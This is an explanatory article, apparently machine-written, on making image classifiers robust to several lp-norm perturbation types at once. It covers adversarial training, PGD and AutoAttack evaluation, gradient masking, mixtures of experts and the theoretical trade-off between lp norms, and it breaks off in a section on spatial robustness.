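# Robustness to several perturbation types at once: adversarial training against multiple l_p norms and mixtures of robust experts

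## What does robustness to several perturbation types mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that turns a picture's pixel values into one score per class ("cat", "truck") and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same cat. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps predicting correctly under such alterations. It is defined only relative to the set of alterations that the attacker may make, which researchers call a threat model or a perturbation type.

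Most defences deal with one perturbation type. A classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel often fails against large changes to a few pixels, and an attacker can use a type that the defender didn't prepare for. Researchers working on multi-norm robustness therefore try to build a system that withstands every type on a list. One approach trains a single network against the whole list. Another keeps several networks, or several versions of some layers, and adds a component that picks among them for each image. Comparing the two approaches takes care because the size of a change and the word "withstand" each have more than one reasonable definition.

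### Three ways to measure a change

Write an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Three norms measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Changing every value by the same amount gives the same ℓ∞ norm as changing just one value by that amount. Each additional change increases the ℓ1 norm, so ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate on few values. The ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε, and ε is called the attacker's budget.

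CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is the usual test bed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set its CIFAR-10 budgets at ε∞ = 8/255 and ε2 = 0.5. Screens and files store each colour value in 256 levels, so 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. The common ℓ1 budget is 12, which Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) used in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows. They are still conventions, and they vary a little. Maini and colleagues set ε∞ to 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and work on larger images uses other values, so accuracies under different budgets are not directly comparable.

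Croce and colleagues also concede that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. Most people would not notice a slight rotation of a photograph, but it is a very large change when measured in any of the three norms.

### The geometry of one CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. With this many dimensions, the three norms of a single perturbation can differ greatly.

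Suppose the attacker moves every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.0314. This perturbation is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Its ℓ2 length is 0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and its ℓ1 length is 0.0314 × 3,072 ≈ 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. If the attacker instead uses the whole ℓ2 budget on one value, that value moves by 0.5, which is sixteen times what ℓ∞ permits and enough to take a middle tone to black. The ℓ1 budget allows even larger changes to a few values, enough to move twelve of them all the way from 0 to 1.

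| Change to the image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Budget* | *0.0314* | *0.5* | *12* |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.0314 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 3,072 values by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

The examples in the table show that none of the three balls contains another. Shifting all values by 8/255 gives a point inside the ℓ∞ ball but outside the other two. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a point inside the ℓ2 ball but outside the ℓ∞ ball, and spreading the same ℓ2 budget evenly gives a point outside the ℓ1 ball. The point with twelve full changes is inside only the ℓ1 ball.

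Whether one ball contains the other depends on the budgets. The ℓ1 size of any perturbation lies between its ℓ∞ size and d times its ℓ∞ size, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls each contain perturbations outside the other only if ε1 is larger than ε∞ and smaller than d·ε∞, which is 96.4 here. Outside that range, one ball contains the other and a defence against the larger ball covers both, as Croce and Hein (2022) make explicit in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is well inside the range.

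The balls do overlap. A shift of 3,000 values by one brightness level each satisfies all three budgets. Croce and Hein also give a formula for the shortest ℓ2 change that gets outside both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ ball:

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.22.$$

The shortest change, in ℓ2 norm, that reaches both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits changes one value by the full ℓ∞ limit and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other 3,071. Its ℓ2 norm is about 0.22, so every change with a smaller ℓ2 norm is already in the ℓ1 ball or the ℓ∞ ball. The usual ℓ2 budget is more than twice that, so the ℓ2 ball adds changes that neither of the others contains.

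Every value in the altered image must stay between 0 and 1, a constraint that matters mostly for ℓ1. A value of 0.7 can fall by 0.7 but rise by only 0.3, so the twelve full changes in the table are possible only for values that start at 0 or 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that, for an image of uniformly random values, the best single ℓ1 step under this constraint changes, on average, a number of values on the order of twice the budget. With ε1 = 12 that is about two dozen, still under 1% of the image's values.

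### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

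Here x is an image, y its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution of these pairs, and S the perturbation type, for instance the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimisation trains the weights. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the training program attacks each image against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, and updates the weights.

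The worst δ changes whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that the gradient can be computed with δ held fixed. Maini and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires an exact solution to the inner problem, which nobody has for a deep network, so strictly it does not apply, and the case for adversarial training is empirical.

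For several perturbation types, S becomes the union of the balls, and the same formula defines union training. The union's shape makes it awkward to search, and methods differ mainly in how they do so. The simplest run a separate attack for each norm and train either on the strongest result (MAX) or on all of them (AVG).

The standard attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is slightly off, because the attack climbs the loss. One step is

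$$\delta^{(t+1)} = P_\varepsilon\big(\delta^{(t)} + v\big), \qquad v = \arg\max_{\|u\|_p\le\alpha} u\cdot g,$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current δ, α is the step size and P is the projection onto the ball. In words: find out how the loss responds to each value, take the step of size α that raises the loss fastest according to that gradient, and if the result exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.

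The direction that increases the loss fastest depends on the norm. For an image with only three values and gradient (2, −3, 6), ℓ∞ allows every value to move by α at once, so the best step is α·(1, −1, 1), the sign of the gradient. Under ℓ2, the best step is the gradient scaled to length α, which gives α·(2/7, −3/7, 6/7). Under ℓ1, the best step changes only the most sensitive value, which gives α·(0, 0, 1). Moving one value per step is far too slow on a real image, so practical ℓ1 attacks move several of the most sensitive values together.

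The projections differ too. For ℓ∞, the program clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. With steps of 2/255 in a constant direction, an entry reaches the limit after four steps, and the clip undoes the fifth. For ℓ2, the program scales δ down until its length is ε. For ℓ1, it subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every entry, setting to zero any entry that would change sign, until the magnitudes sum to ε.

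The pixel range also affects how ℓ1 robustness is measured. Two earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ℓ1 ball first and then clipped to [0, 1]. Croce and Hein proved that this can leave part of the budget unused, because the amount clipped from one value is not reassigned to another. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range takes essentially the same time. Their 2021 attack uses this exact projection and automatically chooses the step size and how many values to change. With it, they showed that prior work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. Union accuracies from before 2021 have the same problem and should be read as optimistic.

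### From attacks to accuracy figures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Per-type accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may use one perturbation type, so a model has separate ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracies. Two common ways to combine these are average accuracy, which is their mean, and union accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly whichever type the attacker uses.

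Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined average and union robustness in terms of error rates. The union error is never smaller than the average error. They judged the average the clearest way to show a trade-off between perturbation types, and the union the more natural measure for security, because a real attacker picks whichever type works on a given image.

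Readers cannot work out union accuracy from a paper that reports only per-type accuracies. If 7 of ten test images survive the ℓ∞ attack, 8 survive the ℓ2 attack and 7 survive the ℓ1 attack, the average accuracy is 73%. The attacks break 3, 2 and 3 images respectively. Union accuracy is 70% if all the breakages fall on the same 3 images, and 20% if they fall on 8 different ones. Every multiple of ten in between is also possible. Calculating union accuracy therefore requires checking whether each image survives all three attacks.

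Trained networks show both patterns. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, against ℓ∞ attacks alone and measured 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞, 59.7% under ℓ2 and 6.3% under ℓ1. Its union accuracy was also 6.3%, because nearly every image that survived the ℓ1 attack also survived the other two. The average of the three accuracies, 38.0%, obscures how weak the model is against ℓ1 attacks. The same network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 27.3%, 68.7% and 25.3%, in the same order. Its union accuracy was 20.9%, below the worst of the three, so the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks caused errors on partly different images.

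Even the union does not cover every blend of perturbation types, because its attacker must choose one type per image. Half an ℓ∞ perturbation plus half an ℓ1 perturbation, for example, can lie outside both balls. Tramèr and Boneh treat an attacker who mixes types this way as a separate and potentially stronger opponent.

All these figures depend on how strong the attack is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack: two self-tuning versions of PGD, a search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a method that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. An image that all four fail to break may still have an adversarial version that none of them found, so the reported robust accuracy is an upper bound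 on the true robust accuracy.

Computing the true value is NP-hard for ℓp balls, even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. How loose the bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images, found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This did not hold for defences in general. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers in 2020, it gave a lower accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 of the classifiers.

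Multiplying all the class scores of a network by a large constant changes no prediction, but it can make the probability of the predicted class round to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and finds no adversarial examples, so the network looks robust. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that do exist. AutoAttack avoids this problem with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. A defence with unusual parts also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed around those parts.

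The 2020 version of AutoAttack covered ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and *Mind the Box* added ℓ1 a year later. Measuring union accuracy over all three norms therefore takes three AutoAttack runs per model. The result is an upper bound on the true union accuracy, because each run can miss adversarial examples.

### Mixtures of experts

The alternative to training one set of weights for everything is to divide the work. A mixture of experts consists of n component networks E₁, …, Eₙ, the experts, and a router G that gives each expert a weight depending on the input. The idea goes back to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, who brought it into large language models, write the output as

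$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\, E_i(x).$$

The router is a small trainable network. It computes one score per expert and usually passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

Under soft routing, which *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) calls dense gating, every expert runs and the output is a weighted blend of their outputs. Sparse routing gives zero weight to all but the k highest-scoring experts, so the others need not run. When k = 1, called top-1 routing, the output is that of the highest-scoring expert.

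Top-1 routing and soft routing can give different predictions for the same input. For example, a router might give expert A a weight of 0.6 and expert B a weight of 0.4. A assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "cat" and 0.45 to "dog", while B assigns 0.10 and 0.90. Top-1 routing runs only A and predicts "cat". Soft routing gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, so it predicts "dog".

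Soft weighting and top-1 routing differ in robustness as well as compute. Soft weights vary smoothly with the image, so the gradient captures how changing the image alters the blend. With top-1 routing, a tiny change to the image can switch experts near a tie, but everywhere else the choice of expert is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. An attack that follows only gradients can therefore fail to exploit the router, even when changing its choice of expert would be the easiest way to cause an error.

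An expert can be a complete classifier or part of a network. In *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021), each expert is a complete classifier trained either on clean images or, as a specialist, against one type of perturbation, and a modified ResNet-18 supplies the soft weights. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, place the experts inside one network. A few selected layers each have four versions and a separate top-1 router, and all inputs share the remaining layers.

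Tramèr and Boneh warned in 2019 that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different perturbation type, may be robust to neither. If an ℓ1 attacker can get images sent to an ℓ∞ specialist like the ResNet-18 above, the prediction comes from a model that withstands ℓ1 attacks on 6.3% of images, no matter how good the ℓ1 specialist is.

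## Why does training against one norm often fail against another?

A specialist usually keeps some accuracy under perturbation types it wasn't trained on, but how much varies widely. The table below combines two sets of CIFAR-10 results. The ResNet-18 rows come from *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, which tests its specialists with PGD at ε2 = 1.0. The WideResNet-28-10 rows come from Croce and Hein, who attacked a larger network with the two self-tuning PGD attacks from AutoAttack, at ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12. Both use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

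| Specialist | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 81.28% | 48.01% | 35.57% | – | – |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 80.73% | 39.29% | 47.97% | – | – |
| ℓ∞, WideResNet-28-10 | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| ℓ2, WideResNet-28-10 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| ℓ1, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.7% | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 30.7% |

In the ResNet-18 rows, using the wrong specialist lowers accuracy by 12.4 points under ℓ2 attacks and 8.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks. An undefended network scores zero under either attack, so most of the robustness transfers between the two norms.

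The ℓ∞ specialist does much worse in the ℓ1 column, where it scores 9.1%, compared with 61.6% for the ℓ1 specialist. A bigger network doesn't close the gap. The strongest ℓ∞-trained model that Croce and Hein tested, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, scored 65.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 29.8% under ℓ∞ attacks and 0.0% under ℓ1 attacks.

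Newer measurements show the same pattern. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, robustness falls by 12.3 points on average when the test covers several norms instead of ℓ∞ alone, and by 23.5 points for the worst norm. The ℓ∞-trained models were again weakest against ℓ1 attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 44.37% under ℓ∞ and 56.99% under ℓ2, with ε2 just above 0.5, for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. Its "Union" column lists 50.68%, the mean of those two numbers, but true union accuracy could not exceed 44.37%.

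### The attacks end up in different regions

Adversarial training only corrects the errors that its own attack finds. If a second attack looks elsewhere, nothing guarantees that the correction helps.

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, worked out how little the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls overlap when they have equal volume. In two dimensions such balls share about 91% of their area, which makes the usual drawing of a circle over a square misleading. For CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 0.03, the ℓ2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 0.8. A point drawn at random from the ℓ∞ ball has a mean squared entry of ε∞²/3, so its ℓ2 length is close to

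$$0.03 \times \sqrt{3{,}072/3} = 0.96,$$

with a standard deviation below 0.01. It almost never falls inside the ℓ2 ball. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, puts the shared fraction of the volume below 10⁻²⁵. (Araujo and colleagues print a far smaller number, because their proof uses 2/3 where the mean square is 1/3. The overlap still vanishes exponentially as the dimension grows.)

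The volume argument is weak evidence about real attacks by itself, because attackers do not pick points at random. Araujo and colleagues also checked where PGD perturbations ended up on CIFAR-10. None of the ℓ2 perturbations lay inside the ℓ∞ ball. Their largest change to any one input value averaged 0.075 against an undefended network and 0.2 against an ℓ∞-trained one, the latter more than six times the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞ perturbations against an ℓ2-trained network had an average ℓ2 length of 1.64, which is about twice the ℓ2 budget and puts them near the corners of the ℓ∞ ball.

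The overlap matters more for an attack that searches for the smallest successful change rather than using its full budget. With Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which is of this kind, 70% of the adversarial examples against an undefended network lay in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. After ℓ∞ training, the share fell to 29% as the attack moved to the part of the ℓ2 ball that training had not covered.

ℓ1 attacks show a similar pattern. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits how far an ℓ1 attack may move any single value, then looks for the tightest limit at which the attack retains 95% of its effect. Against an ℓ1-trained network, AutoAttack's ℓ1 attack met this criterion with a limit of 32/255. Against ℓ∞-trained vision transformers, the same attack met it only with no limit, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This fits the idea that ℓ∞ training still leaves networks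 vulnerable to large, concentrated changes. The evidence is mixed, however, because SLIDE, an older ℓ1 attack, met the criterion on the same kind of model with limits of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on ImageNet.

Geometry explains why training against one norm doesn't guarantee robustness to another, but not why the trained networks keep some accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained network of Araujo and colleagues still classified 37% of images correctly under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 52% for an ℓ2-trained one, even though every perturbation lay outside the region it had trained on. Adversarial training evidently changes a network's behaviour outside that region too, and how far the benefit extends depends on which image features the network learns to rely on.

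### Each norm rewards different features

Tramèr and Boneh illustrate this with an artificial two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time. There are also many weak features, each a noisy number with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly on y's side of zero. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.02·y, one alone is nearly useless, but their sum has mean 200·y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

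An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04. That moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, which turns the sum from a good classifier into a bad one, but the attacker can only push the strong feature from 1 to 0.96. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can either flip the strong feature from 1 to −1 or move the sum by a negligible 2. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours the strong feature, while training against ℓ1 attacks favours the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

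The same tension appears in any classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With weights w, the most that an attacker can shift the score is

$$\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \varepsilon_2 \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$$

under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 respectively. Resisting ℓ∞ attacks calls for a small total weight, which favours relying on a few strong inputs. Resisting ℓ1 attacks calls for no single large weight, which favours spreading the decision over many inputs. The ℓ2 expression penalises both extremes to some degree, so ℓ2 training should help somewhat against each of the others.

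Deep networks are not weighted sums, and the evidence that they face the same choice is indirect. When Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks together, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images but at most 61.1% union accuracy on test images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised the training set because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. But large networks memorise for many reasons, so the gap may have another explanation.

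### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh found that defending against three norms at once was surprisingly hard even on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits that researchers often consider too easy to be interesting. They trained the same small convolutional network in several ways, with perturbation budgets ε∞ = 0.3, ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 10, and tested each version on 1,000 digits. The tests included gradient attacks (PGD for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, SLIDE for ℓ1) and gradient-free attacks, which only query the network's decisions (the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1, the Boundary Attack for ℓ2).

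| Trained against | ℓ∞, PGD | ℓ1, SLIDE | ℓ1, gradient-free | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, gradient-free | Union, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 0.4% |
| All three (AVG) | 76.7% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 77.7% | 64.6% | 49.9% |
| All three (MAX) | 71.7% | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 52.4% |

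The ℓ∞ specialist seems to transfer well only when judged by gradient attacks. Its accuracy under ℓ2 PGD is 78.1%, above the ℓ2 specialist's 74.7%, but the gradient-free attacks cut it to about 15%. An attack without gradients should normally do worse than one with them, as it does against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 specialists, so the reversal is a strong sign of gradient masking.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the network's first layer, where a few filters had become thresholds of the form max(0, α(x − 0.3)), with x the brightness of a pixel. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which leaves the filter's output at zero, so the threshold is a simple and real defence against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise sixteen black pixels to 0.5 and make the filter's output positive at all of them. PGD has trouble finding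 this attack because the filter is flat below 0.3, so its gradient at a black pixel is zero and can't guide the choice of which pixels to raise. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so the flat region doesn't stop it.

The thresholds hide a weakness in the ℓ∞ specialist, but they do more harm in union training, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used for training also follow gradients. Once the network has learned thresholds, those attacks fail and the training loss drops, so training no longer drives the network towards real ℓ1 or ℓ2 robustness. This is why the models trained on all three norms had about 50% union accuracy. If robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to the others, a single model could in principle have reached 71.8%, the accuracy of the weakest specialist on its own norm.

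Croce and Hein later ran the full AutoAttack on MNIST models that Maini and colleagues had trained with AVG and MAX under the same budgets, and measured even lower union accuracies of 21.1% and 20.3%. These were different trained networks, so the results don't directly correct Tramèr and Boneh's figures, but they confirm that training against all three norms can still leave a model highly vulnerable.

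Gradient masking does not explain the CIFAR-10 table at the start of this section. Photographs have many intermediate brightness values, so thresholding at 0.3 offers no comparable shortcut. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE, a gradient-based ℓ1 attack, and 52.7% under the gradient-free ℓ1 attack. The gradient-based attack lowered accuracy more, as expected when gradients are not masked.

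### When robustness does transfer

Robustness transfers best between neighbouring norms. In the WideResNet rows, the ℓ1 specialist has 65.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, only 5.8 points less than the ℓ2 specialist, and the ℓ∞ specialist has 59.7%. Robustness transfers much less between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, as the weighted-sum formulas suggest, and the transfer is uneven. The ℓ1 specialist has 30.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but the ℓ∞ specialist has only 9.1% under ℓ1 attacks.

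How much robustness transfers between norms can depend on the perturbation budgets. With ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball when ε2 is below 0.031 and contains it when ε2 is above 1.74. In either case, robustness on the larger ball guarantees robustness on the smaller one. Between those values, transfer depends on the choice of ε2. The two balls have equal volume at ε2 ≈ 0.84. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 ℓ2 specialist, trained with ε2 = 0.5, has 27.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the ℓ2 specialist in the *MoRE* experiments, trained with ε2 = 1.0, has 39.29%. Some of that difference probably comes from the weaker PGD test used in *MoRE*, but a larger ℓ2 budget should also give more protection against ℓ∞ changes.

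Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) designed their study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, around this problem. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG-based and elastic attacks. A JPEG-based attack changes the image's compressed representation, and an elastic attack warps the picture. They used six or seven budgets for each type, for 32 attacks in total, and ran every attack against every trained network. For each type, the smallest budget was one where training against the attack barely reduced accuracy. The largest was one where the attack either did serious damage despite training or would confuse a person. When they deliberately used mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than the full grid showed them to be.

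At every budget where ℓ∞ training helped, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the other attacks in the grid. Elastic training at large budgets improved accuracy under strong elastic attacks but reduced it under every other type of attack.

The study's accuracies are higher than a modern test would give, for two reasons. Its attacks had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class, and its ℓ1 attack was a Frank-Wolfe method that Tramèr and Boneh found much weaker than SLIDE. Even so, the ranking of ℓ2 above ℓ∞ training reappears in Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests, where an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 scored 25.0% under ℓ∞, 40.5% under ℓ2 and 14.0% under ℓ1, and an ℓ∞-trained one scored 29.8%, 17.7% and 0.0%. The ℓ2 model had trained with a budget of 3, almost exactly the radius at which the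 ℓ2 ball has the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, where the usual ℓ2 budget is well below that radius, ℓ2-trained models fall much further behind ℓ∞-trained ones in ℓ∞ accuracy.

Models trained against the same norm with the same budget can still differ widely in their robustness to another norm. Croce and Hein also tested two ℓ∞-trained ImageNet models from Bai and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. Their ℓ∞ accuracies were nearly equal, at 36.7% and 35.6%, but under ℓ2 attacks the ResNet-50 scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%. The geometry of the balls and the choice of ε can't explain this gap, because both were the same for the two models.

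*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) avoids relying on a single ε by ranking defences on their whole curves of accuracy against budget, separately for each norm. It still finds these failures. An ℓ∞-trained defence ranked first under ℓ∞ but in the bottom half under every other norm. An ℓ1-trained defence ranked near the top under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ0 (the number of changed entries), but near the bottom under ℓ∞.

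## Is the trade-off between norms unavoidable?

The trade-off is unavoidable for at least one artificial problem, the two-class task from the previous section with one strong feature and many weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on this task. Their proof is short, and its steps make it fairly easy to judge how much of it could carry over to photographs.

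### A task that allows only one kind of robustness

The task generates a label y and d + 1 features as follows:

$$y = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1).$$

The strong feature is x₀, with p₀ at least one half. The weak features are independent normal draws with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d, where d is the number of weak features and α is a constant, so each weak feature becomes less informative as d grows while their sum stays equally informative.

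In Theorem 1, the ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 2η and the ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 2. With these budgets, every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 achieves this bound.

The proof is easiest to follow when x₀ always equals the label. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, and the ℓ1 attacker uses its whole budget to perturb x₀.

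| True label | Attack | x₀ afterwards | Mean of each weak feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞: subtract 2η from every weak feature | +1 | −η |
| −1 | ℓ1: add 2 to x₀ | +1 | −η |
| −1 | ℓ∞: add 2η to every weak feature | −1 | +η |
| +1 | ℓ1: subtract 2 from x₀ | −1 | +η |

The top two rows describe the same distribution of inputs, although the true labels are opposite, and so do the bottom two. A classifier sees only the input, so it can't treat the two cases differently. Let a be the probability that it answers +1 on inputs from the top two rows, and b the probability that it answers +1 on inputs from the bottom two. Its accuracies are

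$$\text{under } \ell_\infty:\ \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b), \qquad \text{under } \ell_1:\ \tfrac12(1-a) + \tfrac12 b,$$

and they add up to exactly 1. Whatever the classifier gains under one attack it loses under the other. A stronger attack of either type can only lower the total, so the average accuracy is at most 1/2, and so is the union accuracy, which never exceeds the average. Nothing in the argument depends on how the classifier works inside, so the bound also covers a mixture of experts together with its router.

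With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the weak features are slightly stronger than in the previous section's example, and their sum has mean 300·y and standard deviation 100. The sign of this sum gives the right label for about 99.9% of inputs, whether clean or under the ℓ1 attack, but for only about 0.1% after an ℓ∞ change of 0.06. A classifier that uses only x₀ is 100% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack and 0% accurate under the ℓ1 attack.

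If x₀ is sometimes wrong, the ℓ1 attacker in the paper's appendix replaces it with −x₀. The flipped feature equals −y with probability p₀, which is how x₀ behaves for the opposite label, so the four cases pair up as before and the accuracies again add up to 1. This attack is not optimal, because the flip corrects x₀ whenever it was already wrong. With p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that relies on x₀ scores 95% under the ℓ∞ attack and 5% under the flip. A stronger ℓ1 attacker would flip x₀ only when it is correct, reducing the 5% to zero. The bound also holds against this stronger attacker, since it can only lower the accuracy further.

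The trade-off depends heavily on the perturbation budgets. If ε∞ falls from 0.06 to 0.02 in the example, the ℓ∞ attacker can only lower the mean of the sum from 300 to 100. The sign of the sum is then correct for 84% of inputs under ℓ∞ attacks and 99.9% under ℓ1 attacks, so one simple classifier resists both. The conflict is total only when each attacker can completely reverse the features that the other leaves intact.

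Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. Flipping x₀ takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, flipping all the weak features takes a perturbation of size 0.06 in ℓ∞, 6 in ℓ2 and 600 in ℓ1. As d grows with α fixed, the ℓ∞ size shrinks towards zero, the ℓ1 size grows without limit and the ℓ2 size stays at 6. So ℓ2 separates the norms in which the weak features are more vulnerable from those in which the strong one is.

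### Rotations and translations

On the same task, robustness to ℓ∞ changes conflicts with robustness to small movements of the image. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that state-of-the-art image networks were vulnerable to rotations and translations, and that gradient-based attacks could not reliably find the most damaging ones.

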